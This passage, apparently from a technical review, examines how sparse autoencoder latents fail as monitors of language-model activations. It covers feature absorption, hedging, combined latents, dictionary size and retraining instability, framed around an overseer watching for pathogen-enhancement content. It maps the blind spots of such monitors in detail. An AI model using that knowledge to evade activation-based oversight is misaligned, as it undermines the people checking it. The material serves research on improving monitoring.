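Real latents are less accurate than those in the grid, and a combined rule misses a text whenever either latent does. If the organism and activity latents each fired on 80% of the monitored texts, and their misses were independent, both would fire on only 64%. The rule can also raise false alarms, since a text about altering yeast that mentions a virus in passing may activate both latents.

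The misses may well be related, because adding detail to a phrase can switch latents off. Bolik and colleagues gave models short sentences such as "This is a shovel" and then added compatible adjectives, such as "yellow". A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the latents that fired on the noun should have stayed on. Typically 20 to 60% of them switched off, and the share grew as the researchers added more adjectives. The pattern was broadly similar in models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

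So a latent that fires reliably on "virus" might not fire on that word when the sentence is about altering a virus. Part of the loss may be due to feature absorption, in which a narrow latent fires in place of a broad one. Bolik and colleagues doubt that absorption explains most of the loss, because SAEs designed to reduce it showed much the same pattern. The figures cover all latents active on a noun, including ones no overseer would choose, so a carefully selected organism latent could be more stable. In the middle layers of the smallest model, about 60% of the lost latents had also been active in earlier layers, so reading several layers might recover some of them.

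### Latents that combine several ideas

A larger dictionary can make the combined rule unnecessary by giving individual cells their own latents, as in the "blue square" example from Leask and colleagues. With three colours and three shapes, a dictionary needs nine latents to cover every combination, instead of six for the separate colours and shapes, but each object activates one latent instead of two. If a dictionary had a latent for each cell in the grid of organisms and activities, two of those latents would together match the monitored domain exactly.

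An SAE needs 70 latents if it represents 50 organisms and 20 activities separately, but 1,000 if it has one for every pairing of organism and activity. An overseer would then have to find all the relevant latents, and missing a few would lower recall without any visible sign.

Leask and colleagues tested whether real latents are combinations by using a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on another SAE's latent directions instead of a network's activations. They took an SAE with 49,152 latents, trained on GPT-2 small, and trained a meta-SAE to rebuild each latent's direction from about four of 2,304 "meta-latents". With so few meta-latents, the meta-SAE can't store each direction separately, so it has to learn parts that many latents share.

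Their best-known example is a latent that fires on references to Albert Einstein. Bussmann and colleagues give the strength of each part. If $w$ is the direction of the latent and each $m$ is the direction of a meta-latent, then approximately

$$w_{\text{Einstein}} \approx 0.31\,m_{\text{science}} + 0.30\,m_{\text{famous}} + 0.25\,m_{\text{space}} + 0.21\,m_{\text{German}} + 0.20\,m_{\text{energy}} + 0.19\,m_{\text{capital E}}$$

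The latents that a subject splits into are recognisable but generic. The physics latents concern electricity, energy and outer space rather than relativity, presumably because relativity is a rarer subject.

Overall, the meta-SAE accounted for 55% of the variance in the latents' directions, so these sums leave out nearly half of it. To test whether the parts were informative, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to pick the matching latent from five options. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing. That is good evidence that the parts are related to the whole, but the four wrong options were random latents, so the test did not require telling Einstein from another German physicist.

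Bussmann and colleagues report an informal experiment in which changing the parts also changed the model's predictions. When they switched off GPT-2's Tokyo latent and switched on its Paris latent, the model predicted that Tokyo was in France, that its language was French and that its currency was the euro. By changing meta-latents instead, they found a combination that changed the language and currency in the same way but kept Tokyo in Japan.

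### Whether combined latents are a defect

A combined latent is a defect for researchers who want the basic units of a network's computation. It hides its parts, and strengthening it to change one aspect of the model's behaviour changes the others too. In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) tries to prevent such latents by training the SAE and a meta-SAE together. The main SAE is penalised whenever the meta-SAE can easily rebuild one of its directions, which pushes it towards latents that are not sums of shared parts.

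The improvement on GPT-2 large was modest. The average correlation between latents' firing fell by 7.5%, and a score for how accurately written descriptions predicted when latents fired rose by 7.6%, from 0.230 to 0.248 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Reconstruction error rose by 9.3%. In one of the clearer successes, a latent for the word "too" split into one for "too hot" and another for "me too".

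Separating the two senses of "too" would help almost anyone, because they have little in common. Einstein is different, because being a scientist, being famous and being German always go together in texts about him. Levinson accepts that "Einstein" may be a good use of a latent. Bussmann and colleagues make a similar point by comparing latents with the levels at which scientists study nature. Atoms are more basic than molecules, but molecules are the better unit for some purposes.

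Pathogen enhancement involves an organism, an operation and a change in a dangerous property, and the domain is present only when all three occur together. A latent that fired on exactly that combination would therefore suit an overseer better than a separate latent for each part. Penalising combined latents could remove the one the overseer needs.

A sparse autoencoder's loss favors latents for combinations of concepts that help it reconstruct activations accurately with few active latents, and these are mostly common combinations. A latent for flu vaccination is therefore much more likely than one for enhancing a virus. If a latent for enhancement did appear, it might cover only one virus or one style of writing, and its strongest examples could look convincing whether its coverage was narrow or broad.

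## Why a broad latent misses specific cases

A broad latent can look reliable but fail to fire on one narrow part of its subject. For example, a latent labelled "infectious disease" might fire on thousands of texts about infection but never on texts about one virus. In feature absorption, a narrower latent, here one for the virus, fires instead of the broad one and supplies the broad category's direction along with its own. Chanin and colleagues, who named the effect, say it creates an "interpretability illusion" because the broad latent seems to match its label.

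### Why training favours absorption

Suppose a network has a parent feature for infectious disease, with direction $p$, and a child feature for one virus, with direction $c$. The two directions are perpendicular and have length one, and each feature has strength 1 when it is present. A text about infection in general gives $x = p$. A text about the virus is also about infection, so it gives $x = p + c$. An SAE with two latents could encode these texts in either of two ways:

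| Encoding | Directions of the two latents | Active on $p$ | Active on $p + c$ | Total activity on $p + c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | $p$ and $c$ | first at 1 | both at 1 | 2 |
| Absorbed | $p$ and $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$ | first at 1 | second at 1.41 | 1.41 |

Both encodings reconstruct both texts exactly, but the absorbed one has less total activity. Training therefore favours it, as it favoured the diagonal latent in the flu-vaccine example.

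The first latent can stay inactive on the virus if its encoder has weights $p - c$, like those of the influenza latent in that example. Its decoder direction is still exactly $p$. A researcher who compared that direction with the network's feature for infectious disease would find a perfect match, and might wrongly conclude that the latent detects the feature wherever it occurs.

Absorption works here because the child never occurs without the parent. If some texts had the virus feature but not the infection feature, so that $x = c$, the absorbed pair's best reconstruction would set the second latent to 0.71 and leave a squared error of 0.5, while the faithful pair would leave no error. Unless the penalty were very strong, the SAE would then do better with a separate latent for each feature.

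Training can also reach the absorbed encoding gradually. Chanin and colleagues prove this with a number $\delta$ that measures how far absorption has gone, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The parent latent's encoder is $p - \delta c$ and the child latent's decoder is $c + \delta p$. Reconstruction is exact for every value of $\delta$, and the total activity on a virus text is $2 - \delta$. Their proof puts no limit on the decoder's length, so the cost falls from 2 to 1. With decoder directions held at length one, the child latent has to be more active to make up for it, and the cost on a virus text is

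$$(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$$

which falls from 2 to 1.41. Either way the cost falls steadily, so even slight absorption lowers the loss and more absorption lowers it further. The average saving over the training data is also proportional to how often the child occurs, so the pressure is weakest for rare children.

### A test with known features

Chanin and colleagues checked the argument on artificial data, where they knew the true features. They used four perpendicular features in a 50-dimensional space, one present in 25% of inputs and the other three in 5% each. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them perfectly. The researchers then made one of the 5% features (the child) appear only when the 25% feature (the parent) did, while keeping its frequency at 5%. The SAE absorbed the parent into the child's latent, and the parent's latent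 stopped firing whenever the child was present. The SAE still recovered the other two features perfectly.

A monitor that watched the parent latent would give these results on 1,000 inputs:

| Inputs | Number | Flagged | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent without child | 200 | 200 | 100% |
| Parent with child | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| All inputs with the parent | 250 | 200 | 80% |

The broad latent has 100% precision and an F1 of 0.89, so it would pass for a good detector. The gap is even harder to notice when the child is rarer. If only 5 of the 250 inputs had the child, overall recall would be 98%, and an overseer would have little reason to investigate the other 2%. Flagging an input when either latent fires would fix the problem completely, but the overseer would need to know that the second latent exists.

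Absorption was less complete when the researchers made the artificial data more realistic. When the parent's strength varied a little, its latent still fired alongside the child, but at about 0.22 instead of 1, and it stopped firing once the parent's strength fell to 0.75. In another test, where the child appeared without the parent 5% of the time, the parent latent fired at 0.67 when both were present. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption. A monitor that counts any activity would still catch these cases, but one with a threshold of 0.5 would miss those in the first test.

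The effect doesn't depend on the particular penalty either. The researchers also trained an SAE that limits how many latents can be active at once instead of penalizing total activity. It absorbed the parent too, because using one latent instead of two lets another latent be active.

Later work on artificial data shows the limits of this account. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, cites a proof that the best possible dictionary for two nested features is the absorbed one, with one direction on the parent and the other on the normalised sum. Plascencia trained SAEs on a harder problem, with 256 features overlapping in 64 dimensions and about eight present at a time. Across 200 training runs and another 3,300 with a faster method, no SAE recovered all the features, and none had a latent that met a strict definition of merging two of them.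 In the 200 main runs, the SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but their codes were 10 to 28 times denser than the true ones.

The derivation shows why absorption lowers the loss, but not how often it will occur in trained SAEs. Plascencia used a basic SAE design without the refinements that researchers usually add, and many of the SAE's latents were far from any true feature. An SAE has to find the parent and child at least roughly before one can absorb the other. Researchers have to measure whether SAEs for real language models do so.

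### The letter S and the word "short"

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in Gemma 2 2B, using the same first-letter categories as in their count of splits. They gave the model prompts that listed a few words with their first letters and ended with a new word whose first letter it had to supply. They read the activations at the new word, trained a linear probe for each letter, and found the latent whose encoder direction was closest to each probe's. Some of these latents detected their letters well, but no SAE performed as well as the probes. Letter latents in the sparsest SAEs tended to have high precision and low recall, while those in the densest tended to have low precision and high recall.

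One of these latents, number 6510 in an SAE with about 16,000 latents, appeared to detect words that start with S. It had an F1 of 0.81 and fired on most such words, but not on "short". Another latent, number 1085, fired on "short" and its variants, such as "SHORT". Latent 1085's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it was about five times as active on "short" as latent 6510 normally was on the words it fired on, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

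The researchers then tested whether the model used that contribution. They set each latent to zero in turn, a procedure called ablation, and measured how far the model's score for the correct letter fell relative to its average score for the other letters. Ablating latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. They repeated the test after removing only the part of latent 1085 along the probe's direction. Ablating the rest of the latent had no significant effect, so the removed part had carried the information about the letter.

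The model could spell "short", and the probe could identify the letter from the model's activations, so the gap was in the SAE, not the model.

### Counting absorbed cases

To find out how common this is, Chanin and colleagues defined an absorption rate, which they measure for each letter as follows:

1. Find the main latents for the letter, including any splits, with the k-sparse probing method described earlier.
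2. Collect the words that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent.
3. Estimate the effect of ablating each latent that is active on those words.
4. Count a word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than any other latent's.

The rate is then

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{absorbed words}}{\text{words the probe classifies correctly}}$$

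Suppose the probe correctly identifies 1,000 words that start with S and the main latents miss 200 of them. If 80 of the 200 pass the last test, the absorption rate is 8%, even though the latents miss 20% of the words.

Absorption rates were higher in wider and sparser SAEs, and they varied widely by letter. The researchers also trained their own SAEs on the first eight layers of two other small models, Meta's Llama 3.2 1B and Alibaba's Qwen2 0.5B. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including these and hundreds that others had published.

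Chanin and colleagues think their metric probably undercounts absorption. It counts a case only if the main latents don't activate at all, so it misses partial absorption. It also requires one dominant replacement latent, so it misses cases where several latents together replace the main ones. And it can't measure absorption beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the information about the letter to a later position in the text, and ablating latents at the original word has little effect. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a standard set of tests for SAEs, revises the metric to cover all three situations.

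Counting partial absorption can greatly increase the measured rate. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the first-letter test on an SAE for Mistral-7B, a larger open-weight model. In 17% of cases, the main latents were nearly inactive and another latent activated in their place. On a measure that also counts partial absorption, the average was 66%.

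The absorbing latents are also less tidy than the derivation suggests. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) examined 36 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. In one, the main latent for S missed 682 words and word pieces starting with S. A latent for the fragment "st" covered 306 of them, but it also fired on "estanding", which doesn't start with S. Almost none of the absorbing latents fitted neatly inside the parent's category, and about half of the tokens that activated them began with other letters. Sometimes the missed cases were spread across many latents for particular words, each covering about 1%. An overseer therefore can't find the absorbing latents just by listing those that fire only within the monitored subject.

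Latents also miss cases for reasons other than absorption, so the absorption rate is a poor measure of how much a latent misses overall. Zhang and colleagues found that, across SAEs, the rate had a correlation of 0.95 with the share of cases where the main latent failed to activate and another activated instead, but only 0.15 with the share of all misses.

Allowing more latents to be active reduces absorption. Zhang and colleagues found that as L0 increased, the chance that the parent latent fired when the child latent did rose from 41% to 91% and then 99%. But at 99%, the latents had become so broad that they also responded to unrelated things.

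### Hard and soft absorption

Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, distinguish two forms of absorption. In hard absorption, the child latent fires and the parent latent does not, as with "short". In soft absorption, both fire, but the parent tends to weaken as the child gets stronger.

The encoder from the earlier derivation can produce both. Suppose absorption has gone 40% of the way, so the parent latent's encoder is $p - 0.4c$, and the infection feature stays at strength 1 while the virus feature varies:

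| Strength of the virus feature | Activity of the infection latent |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.2 |
| 2.5 or more | 0 |

The infection latent activates less the more strongly a text concerns the virus, until soft absorption becomes hard. This is a serious problem for a monitor that sends human reviewers the texts on which a latent is most active, because the texts most clearly about the virus would rank near the bottom.

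Grandien and colleagues looked for soft absorption in SAEs trained on image models. They paired latents as parent and child based on how often they fired together on 500,000 images, then tested the pairs on another 500,000. One test measured how often the parent latent was at least as active as the child when both fired. Another measured whether the parent's activity rose and fell with that of its most active child. An ordinary SAE scored poorly on both. Selecting pairs that fire together excluded most hard absorption, so these scores mainly reflect the soft form. SAE designs meant to prevent absorption reduced the hard form but were still prone to the soft one.

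A weak parent signal isn't always an error. Grandien and colleagues point out that a model may be more certain that a picture shows an egg than that the egg came from a chicken. They therefore test averages over many images. Because they tested only images, their results don't show how common soft absorption is in text.

### When the narrow case has no latent

An SAE can absorb a parent into a child only if it has a latent for the child. Many rare subjects probably don't have their own latent, and a different distortion then affects the broad latent. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that when an SAE has too few latents to represent two correlated features separately, it mixes some of one into the latent for the other.

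The reconstruction error causes feature hedging, rather than the sparsity penalty. Suppose an SAE has only one latent for the infection and virus features. Infection appears alone in 30% of texts and with the virus in another 10%. A latent that points exactly along the infection feature reconstructs the infection-only texts perfectly but leaves out the virus in the others, for an average squared error of 0.10. If the latent leans about 17 degrees towards the virus feature, the average error drops to about 0.07, because the SAE does slightly worse on the infection-only texts but much better on the texts with both features.

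In this example, hedging makes the infection latent respond more strongly to the virus, whereas absorption would make it respond less. But hedging can also weaken a latent's response when two features rarely occur together, because the SAE may mix a negative amount of one feature into the latent for the other. A virology latent might then respond less to a text on crop viruses, because most virology texts don't mention crops.

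To measure hedging in real SAEs, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it. They then calculated how far the old latents' directions had shifted along the new latents' directions, and subtracted the shift expected by chance. In one case study, they added a single latent, which came to fire on code that links a web page to its style sheet. The old latent that changed most responded to "rel", which web pages use for several kinds of link. That latent had apparently been representing part of the narrower feature.

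Hedging was much worse in SAEs with about 4,000 latents or fewer, but even those with 65,536 showed some. Using a smaller dictionary to reduce absorption therefore leads to more hedging. The broad latent's behaviour on a very rare biological agent may depend on whether the SAE has a latent for that agent, which an overseer can't tell from the broad latent alone.

### From spelling to biology

The word "short" always starts with S, but the link between a biological agent and biology is looser. At least three things would have to be true for a "biology" latent to fail to activate on one named agent.

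Absorption could explain the miss only if the network represents biology and the agent as separate features at the same point in the text. If no biology feature were active when the network processed the agent's name, the SAE would have nothing to absorb, and the gap would come from the network itself.

Nearly every mention of the agent in the SAE's training text would also have to involve biology. Anthrax is also a heavy metal band, and a news story about Ebola may be mostly about travel rules. Judging by the artificial data, names like these should cause only partial absorption. A technical name that appears only in scientific writing comes closer to the strict implication in the derivation.

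Finally, the SAE would need a latent for the agent, and it is less likely to have one if the agent's name is rare. The agents most at risk are therefore probably those common enough to have their own latent but specialised enough to appear almost only in biological text.

Even then, a monitor might not miss the whole passage. A first letter is a property of a single word, but a passage about biology usually contains many biological words. If the latent doesn't activate on an agent's name but does activate on "infection" and "vaccine" nearby, a monitor that flags a passage when any word activates the latent will still flag it. The monitor is more likely to miss a short question in which the name is the only biological word. Longer passages could also be missed if the agent's feature stays active from word to word, because its latent could then replace the biology latent throughout.

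Researchers have apparently not yet measured absorption on a subject such as virology. *Feature Hedging* mentions a latent for American cities that fails on New York and Detroit, and Karvonen and colleagues mention pigs and mammals, but only as illustrations. Newer work still relies on spelling, such as the first-letter test in *Tree SAE* (2026). In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked six other measures of SAE quality for noise and validity, but left out absorption because it diagnoses one specific failure rather than overall quality.

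The nearest evidence comes from Dalili and Mahdavi, who used natural text and SAEs for GPT-2 small to measure absorption on ten families of words, including countries, US cities, languages and animals. When partial absorption is counted, the three standard SAE designs they tested averaged between 46% and 55%. One design scored 55% on word families but only 25% on first letters, so absorption may well be worse for categories of meaning than for spelling.

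These results may overstate absorption in the strict sense. Dalili and Mahdavi argue that some word families occupy several dimensions in the network, as the months do when arranged in a circle, so no single latent could cover them even without a sparsity penalty. To support this, they built an SAE whose units could each span several dimensions. Increasing the dimensions per unit from two to six reduced absorption from 43% to 24% on word families, but only from 14% to 11% on first letters. A broad subject such as biology could also occupy several dimensions. An overseer would see the same missed cases whatever the cause, but weakening the sparsity penalty would help only if the penalty caused them.

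Zhang and colleagues also give some mixed evidence on meaning. They found that latents for weekdays often fired where the latent for "time" did not. But some broad latents covered their narrower cases, such as one for news media that fired on most mentions of Reuters and CNN.

Researchers could adapt the first-letter test to biology by replacing the letters with subjects and the words with agents named in ordinary sentences. They would look for agents that a linear probe classifies as biology but the biology latent misses, then check which latents fire instead. Biology labels would be easy to produce, but for pathogen enhancement, some apparent cases of absorption could be disagreements about the labels.

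## How dictionary size changes the categories found

Researchers choose an SAE's dictionary size before they train it, and the choice affects which categories they find. A large SAE may have a latent for influenza where a small one has none. The large SAE may have recovered a category the model already had, or it may only have divided the same activations differently. If larger SAEs mostly recover the model's own categories, an overseer should use the largest one available. If they mostly divide the activations differently, no size is correct, and the overseer has to look for one that happens to suit the domain.

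### Which subjects get a latent

Templeton and colleagues checked how completely their 2024 SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet covered families of related concepts. They gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", took the five most active latents on the last token, and had Sonnet describe what each one responded to. A person then judged whether any description identified the specific concept. A description of mid-20th-century physicists in general didn't count, but one that added "especially Richard Feynman" was just specific enough.

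Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in their largest SAE. The model evidently had information about the rest that the SAE did not capture.

Whether a concept had a latent depended closely on how often it appeared in the training text. The team tested this with chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, using 100 to 200 single-word names from each group. Frequently mentioned elements almost always had a latent, while rarely mentioned ones did not. The relevant measure of an SAE's size was its number of alive latents, meaning those that fired at least once on a sample of 10 million tokens. In all three SAEs, a concept became more likely than not to have a latent at a frequency slightly below one over that number:

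| Latents | Share dead | Alive latents | One over the number alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1 million | 1 in 1 million tokens |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | 1 in 12 million tokens |

By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion alive latents, more than 80 times as many as the largest SAE had. Templeton and colleagues expect the training data needed to grow in proportion to the number of latents, and training compute is proportional to the number of latents multiplied by the amount of data. If the share of dead latents stayed the same, the larger SAE would take roughly 7,000 times as much compute to train.

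Pathogen enhancement's frequency is hard to estimate by this measure because the rule comes from single words. Suppose one 1,000-token document in every billion tokens of text is about the subject. Counted once per document, the concept has a frequency of one in a billion, which is far too rare to expect a latent for it. But if the network's feature is active throughout the document, it is present on one token in a million, and even the smallest of the three SAEs might have a latent for it. An overseer could also raise the frequency by training an SAE on extra biology text. Templeton and colleagues couldn't tell whether frequency in the SAE's training text or in the model's mattered more, because the two were very similar.

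The rule also assumes that new latents go to new concepts. But some features may be manifolds, which are curves or surfaces in activation space, such as the circle formed by the days of the week. An SAE can use more and more latents to fit one manifold more closely. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) derives a favourable case, in which extra latents on one manifold soon stop helping much and the number of features discovered grows in proportion to dictionary size. If the extra latents kept helping, common subjects could take up latents that rare ones need.

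### Stitching two dictionaries together

The extra latents in a larger SAE could cover more of the model's features or divide the same ones more finely. Leask and colleagues distinguished these possibilities by moving latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measuring the reconstruction error, a method they call SAE stitching.

Suppose an activation is $(2, 2)$ and the small SAE reconstructs only $(2, 0)$, for a squared error of 4. Adding a latent that supplies $(0, 2)$ removes the error, so that latent carries information the small SAE lacked. Adding one that supplies another $(2, 0)$ produces $(4, 0)$ and raises the error to 8, because the reconstruction now includes the same information twice. The researchers call the first kind a novel latent and the second a reconstruction latent. A reconstruction latent can still be added if its counterparts in the small SAE are removed at the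 same time.

Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so Leask and colleagues sorted them by direction. For each latent in the larger SAE, they found the most similar direction in the smaller one, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted latents below a threshold as novel, and set it at 0.7 for GPT-2 small because adding latents below 0.7 tended to reduce the error, while adding those above it tended to increase the error.

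"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" reports results from eight sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on one layer of GPT-2 small. Their dictionaries ranged from 768 to 98,304 latents, with an average of 35 to 44 active per token. In the 1,536-latent SAE, 657 latents (about 43%) were novel, meaning they had no close match in the 768-latent SAE. One of them fired on "make sure", and the most similar latents in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. Adding all the novel latents to the smaller SAE cut its reconstruction error by almost 10%. This suggests that the smaller dictionary missed some features entirely, as well as describing others coarsely.

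Many of the remaining latents divided up what the smaller SAE already covered. Some closely resembled several of the smaller SAE's latents, which suggests they combined them, as the "blue square" latent does. The researchers found similar combinations using meta-SAEs. Increasing the dictionary size therefore added missing information and rearranged what the smaller SAE already captured.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of basic units, and they advise researchers to try several sizes and choose one for the task. Their probing results support this advice. They trained classifiers on the single best latent for each of eight labelled datasets, which covered tasks such as identifying the language of a text. Accuracy did not rise steadily with dictionary size, and the pattern differed between datasets. A size that works well for language identification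 may therefore work poorly for virology.

However, the results don't rule out a fixed set of features in the model. If the model had such a set and the smaller SAE had too few latents to cover it, a larger SAE should find novel latents. The combined latents are harder to explain that way, but they could result from a sparsity setting that favors combinations.

### Retraining with a different random seed

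If SAEs simply uncovered a model's features, two SAEs of the same size should find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on identical data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They then matched latents one to one between the two SAEs to maximize total similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder direction and by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for each.

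For Pythia 160M, a small open language model, only 42% of the 32,768 latents were shared. When the researchers trained nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. For the larger Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,072 latents shared 30%. Some of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 at predicting when the latent fired. So an overseer who found a convincing latent for a virus might lose it by retraining the SAE.

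The overlap fell as the researchers added latents or allowed more to be active, and rose with longer training. Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAEs seem to diverge as they get larger, and that the latents are a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a list of the features the model uses.

How many latents match between SAEs depends heavily on the type of SAE. Leask and colleagues used ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty and found that 94% of latents had a match in another SAE of the same size. Most of the SAEs that Paulo and Belrose tested were TopK SAEs, which, instead of using a penalty, keep only the $k$ most active latents and set the rest to zero.

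In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured this difference using SAEs with 16,384 latents on GPT-2. They called a latent unstable if it reappeared in at most 5% of other training runs and stable if it reappeared in at least 95%. With about 60 latents active, 0.3% of the ReLU SAE's latents were unstable and 81% were stable, while 10% of the TopK SAE's were unstable and 52% were stable. But the ReLU SAE accounted for 83% of the variance in the activations, against 89% for the TopK SAE. An overseer who chose the more repeatable SAE would therefore lose more of the information in the activations.

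The main experiment used 96 TopK SAEs, and the average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. The stable latents accounted for most of the reconstruction. The unstable ones fired less often and mostly responded to spelling, such as words containing "cran". Longer training reduced the share of unstable latents, but about 8% were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

As a group, the unstable latents covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not simply noise, but each SAE divided the region differently. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 20 of 100 features lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, but a typical latent for the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. If a rare biological subject lay in such a region, an overseer might do better to monitor the whole region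 than any one latent.

An SAE can reconstruct activations accurately without having settled on stable latents. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on Gemma 2 2B, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference, but only 2% of its latents strictly matched the reference's. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. More data did not consistently reduce absorption.

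### The theory of atomic features

Peng and colleagues argue that a model can have a fixed set of features even though SAEs keep producing different latents. They start from the linear representation hypothesis and suppose that the model has $M$ features in total, which they call atomic, and uses at most $K$ of them for any one text.

Their uniqueness theorem compares this set with any other dictionary that represents every text exactly. Any such dictionary must use at least $K$ features for some text. One with fewer than $M$ features in total must use at least $2K$ for some text, and one with $M$ features that never uses more than $K$ per text must be the same dictionary with its entries in a different order. For example, if a model has 10,000 features and uses at most 20 at a time, a dictionary of 9,999 would need at least 40 for some text.

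The theorem requires the features to occur in every combination, with strengths that vary independently. This rules out shortcuts such as the diagonal latent in the earlier flu-vaccine example. That latent could represent influenza and vaccination together because both had strength 2. If some texts had strengths of 2 and 1, the diagonal latent alone would no longer be enough. Real text doesn't contain every combination, so the theorem describes an ideal case. It also assumes the hypothesis is true, so it cannot show that a particular model has atomic features.

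Real SAEs are much smaller than $M$, so Peng and colleagues prove a second result, the recovery principle. It concerns a dictionary with $m$ latents, fewer than the number of features, and the right limit on how many are active. If its reconstruction error is close enough to the lowest possible, the dictionary recovers every feature $i$ whose frequency $p_i$ satisfies

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

where $T(m)$ is the combined frequency of all the features beyond the $m$ most common, and $C$ is a constant. As $m$ grows, $T(m)$ shrinks and the dictionary recovers more of the list, starting with the most common features.

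Peng and colleagues give an intuition for why a small dictionary should contain the model's own features rather than invented combinations. Someone with a very limited vocabulary who saw a tree beside a pavement every day might coin one word for both. To describe a tree on its own, they would then need that word plus another meaning "no pavement", which is no shorter than having separate words. The argument fails if the tree and the pavement always appear together, so it assumes that any feature sometimes occurs without any other.

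The guarantee is weak for rare features. If the $n$th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $1/n^2$, a dictionary of size $m$ is guaranteed to recover only on the order of $\sqrt{m}$ features, so making it 100 times larger raises the guaranteed number only 10 times. If frequency is proportional to $1/n$, which Templeton and colleagues suggest may explain their coverage rule, the guaranteed number hardly grows until the dictionary is nearly as large as the full set of features. In simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered far more features than the theorem guarantees.

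A further theorem extends the principle to parent and child features and predicts that large enough SAEs will have latents for both. Suppose a model has features for pets, cats and dogs. An SAE with room for one latent will learn a mixture of these features that fires on all pets. With room for two, it will learn one latent for "pet and cat" and another for "pet and dog", and neither will fire on both animals. With room for three, it can learn each feature separately, so it again has a general pet latent.

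Peng and colleagues' proof is compatible with Dorrell's proof that an optimal dictionary can't contain both "dog" and "labrador" latents, because the two assume different training rules. Dorrell's assumes a penalty on total activity, which is always lower when a single latent pointing straight at the activation replaces two active ones. Peng and colleagues assume a limit on the number of active latents, with no penalty for staying within it. If the limit is high enough, merging the parent into the child doesn't reduce the SAE's training loss.

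### Three tests

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into a single list of numbers, which software can use to compare texts by meaning. They trained TopK SAEs on about 90 million of these embeddings, with dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 latents, and raised the number of active latents from 32 in the smallest dictionary to 128 in the largest.

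If small SAEs recover the most common features, those features should also appear in larger ones. In one 4,096-latent SAE for each model, 72.6% of latents for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match in all five larger SAEs, where a match is a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. These persistent latents tended to fire more often than the others, as the theory predicts. But latents from larger dictionaries persisted less often. At 32,768 latents, 48.5% persisted for Gemini and 38.9% for Nemotron, even though each needed a match in only two larger SAEs.

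SAEs trained on different texts should also share the features that are common in both. The researchers trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five collections, including one made up of Wikipedia-based datasets and one that excluded them. Between any two collections, 26% to 59% of the directions matched. As a baseline, they used principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions along which data vary most. At most 15% of its directions matched, and usually about 1% did. So the overlap doesn't come just from similarities between the texts.

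The third test was a search for latents that matched known hierarchies: words and their first letters, cities and their countries and continents, and living things from kingdom down to genus. The best latent for each category was chosen on half of the data and scored on the other half. At every level of all three hierarchies, the highest average F1 came from one of the two largest SAEs. The hierarchy of living things is the closest to an overseer's concerns, but the test used only species names, so it shows that latents can sort organisms, not that they can detect what someone is doing to an organism.

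In some cases, a parent disappeared and came back, as the theory predicts. The best Gemini latent for words starting with "a" had these recall scores on held-out words:

| Latents | "ah" words | "ab" words | "ap" words | "as" words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle SAE, separate latents had taken over most of the "ab", "ap" and "as" words. Someone who compared only the first two sizes would have concluded that larger dictionaries destroy broad categories.

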